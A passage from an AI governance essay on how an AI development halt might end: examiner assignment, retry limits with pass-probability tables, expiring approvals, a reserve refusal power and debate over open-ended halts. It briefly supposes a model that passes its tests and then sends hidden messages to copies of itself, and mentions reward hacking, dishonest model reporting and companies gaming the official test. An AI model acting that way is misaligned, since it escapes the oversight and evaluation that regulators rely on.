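A developer that can choose its examiner can look for a lenient one, and an examiner who needs repeat business has a reason to be lenient. The regulator could instead assign examiners at random and pay them from a levy on the whole industry. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a similar reform for pollution auditors at factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants reduced their pollution. The reform also included random rechecks, so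 these results can't be attributed to payment and assignment alone.

Rechecking is harder for AI. A second inspector can measure the same chimney, but two competent examiners could disagree about whether a model reports honestly. Few people outside the companies have the necessary skills, and those who do may hope to work for one later. Examiners would also see valuable secrets. Carlsmith expects this to be a serious problem in an international system, where countries might have to share algorithms before jointly approving a model.

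The fourth safeguard, limiting retries, addresses lucky passes. The table shows how extra attempts at the whole list change the odds, assuming, as before, six independent verdicts that are each right 95% of the time.

| Attempts allowed | Chance that a model with all six problems solved passes | Chance that a model with one problem unsolved passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74% | 4% |
| 2 | 93% | 8% |
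| 3 | 98% | 11% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 18% |
| 20 | Almost 100% | 55% |

Most of the benefit to an honest developer comes from the second attempt. Attempts beyond the third help almost nobody except developers whose models should fail. Even with three attempts, about one honest developer in 50 would be shut out by bad luck, at enormous cost, so the law would need some way to readmit them.

A company could get around the limit by building an imitation of the official test, privately trying hundreds of versions of its model on it, and submitting the best one. Larsen and Dean's logs would reveal this testing if it were done on a large scale, but the company could plausibly describe it as ordinary safety testing. A company could also present a slightly altered model as a new one to get more attempts, so the limit should apply to the company rather than to the model.

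Passes could also expire, perhaps after six months or after any major update. This would help when a test stops measuring what it was meant to, when a company changes the model after passing, or when researchers discover an unlisted problem. The company would have to act to keep its permission, whereas under the FRONTIER Act officials have to act to keep a suspension in force. Repeated testing would cost money, and a pass that expired during a long training run could waste months of work.

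Renewals might also become routine. The hundredth application would probably get less attention than the first, especially if the previous 99 models had done no visible harm. Six months might be too long, since Leicht doubts that even quarterly reports could keep up with AI development in 2027.

Finally, the regulator could keep a reserve power to refuse a model that has passed every item. No other measure here deals as directly with a danger missing from the list. A model might pass all six tests and then, in the week before approval, start sending hidden messages to copies of itself. Without the reserve power, officials would have to let training resume.

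Such a power would bring back the discretion that a checklist is supposed to limit. Companies would find it harder to plan, and an official could use it against a company that had offended the president. Amodei's June proposal is meant to prevent this by restricting the blocking power to his four risks and requiring protection against political favouritism. Written reasons and a quick appeal would also help, though the more proof a court demands, the less useful the power becomes against a danger that nobody yet knows how to measure. Officials may also be too timid to use the power. The FAA left the 737 MAX flying after the first crash, even though it had much clearer evidence than an AI regulator would have and didn't have to explain why a company that had met every written condition should lose billions.

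### Halts without a written ending

One possible response to these complications is to leave the conditions out and let a government end the halt when it thinks the time is right. Companies would then have no test to game, but the halt might never end, or might end for reasons that have nothing to do with safety.

Both outcomes have precedents, and so does a better one. Many countries ban human cloning without stating what would make them lift the ban. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1958, but the Soviet Union resumed in 1961 and the United States followed within weeks. But biologists who paused some genetic engineering experiments in 1974 met the following year and agreed on safety rules that let most of the work go ahead. They had far less money at stake than AI companies do, and the research they paused was mostly their own.

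In *Press Play To Continue*, Leicht objects to a pause mainly because of who would design it. He was responding to a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez that would stop the construction of data centres. He expects any successful bill to need a coalition of people worried about jobs, wealth, the environment and human extinction, with the last group among the weakest. This coalition would probably pass an easy national halt and put off the hard details, such as an enforceable treaty. Money, chips and talent would then move to other countries.

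Leicht says little about how such a halt would end, but his account of the coalition suggests that its members could disagree about when to lift it. A senator who supported the halt to protect jobs would have no reason to lift it just because researchers had solved reward hacking. Written conditions for lifting the halt would commit the coalition before its members discovered this disagreement. But the members might be unable to agree on conditions, in which case the law would pass without any.

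*Contra Leicht on AI Pauses* argues that a pause is meant to buy time to improve the situation, and that Leicht wrongly treats it as drawing a new future at random. Leicht agreed that this was fair, but still expected determined developers to look for other routes to advanced AI, perhaps including some designed to escape notice. If he is right, the downsides of a long halt grow over time, even if the companies subject to it comply.

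Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts thinks there is little risk that a halt would be permanent. Commercial pressure and rivalry with China make that outcome less likely, but they also make an early or arbitrary restart more likely, and that is the greater danger if the alignment problems are still unsolved.

By November, Leicht had come to expect that the United States would soon try to slow AI down. He thinks politicians will shut down a lab or two or ban new models if nobody has prepared a better method. Carlsmith gives a related reason to prepare. He thinks an international halt is easier to design than a system for approving further progress, so governments may be tempted to stop first and work out the rest later. But if they couldn't sustain the halt for long, they would soon need the approval system and would have to write its pass conditions when the pressure to restart was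 greatest.
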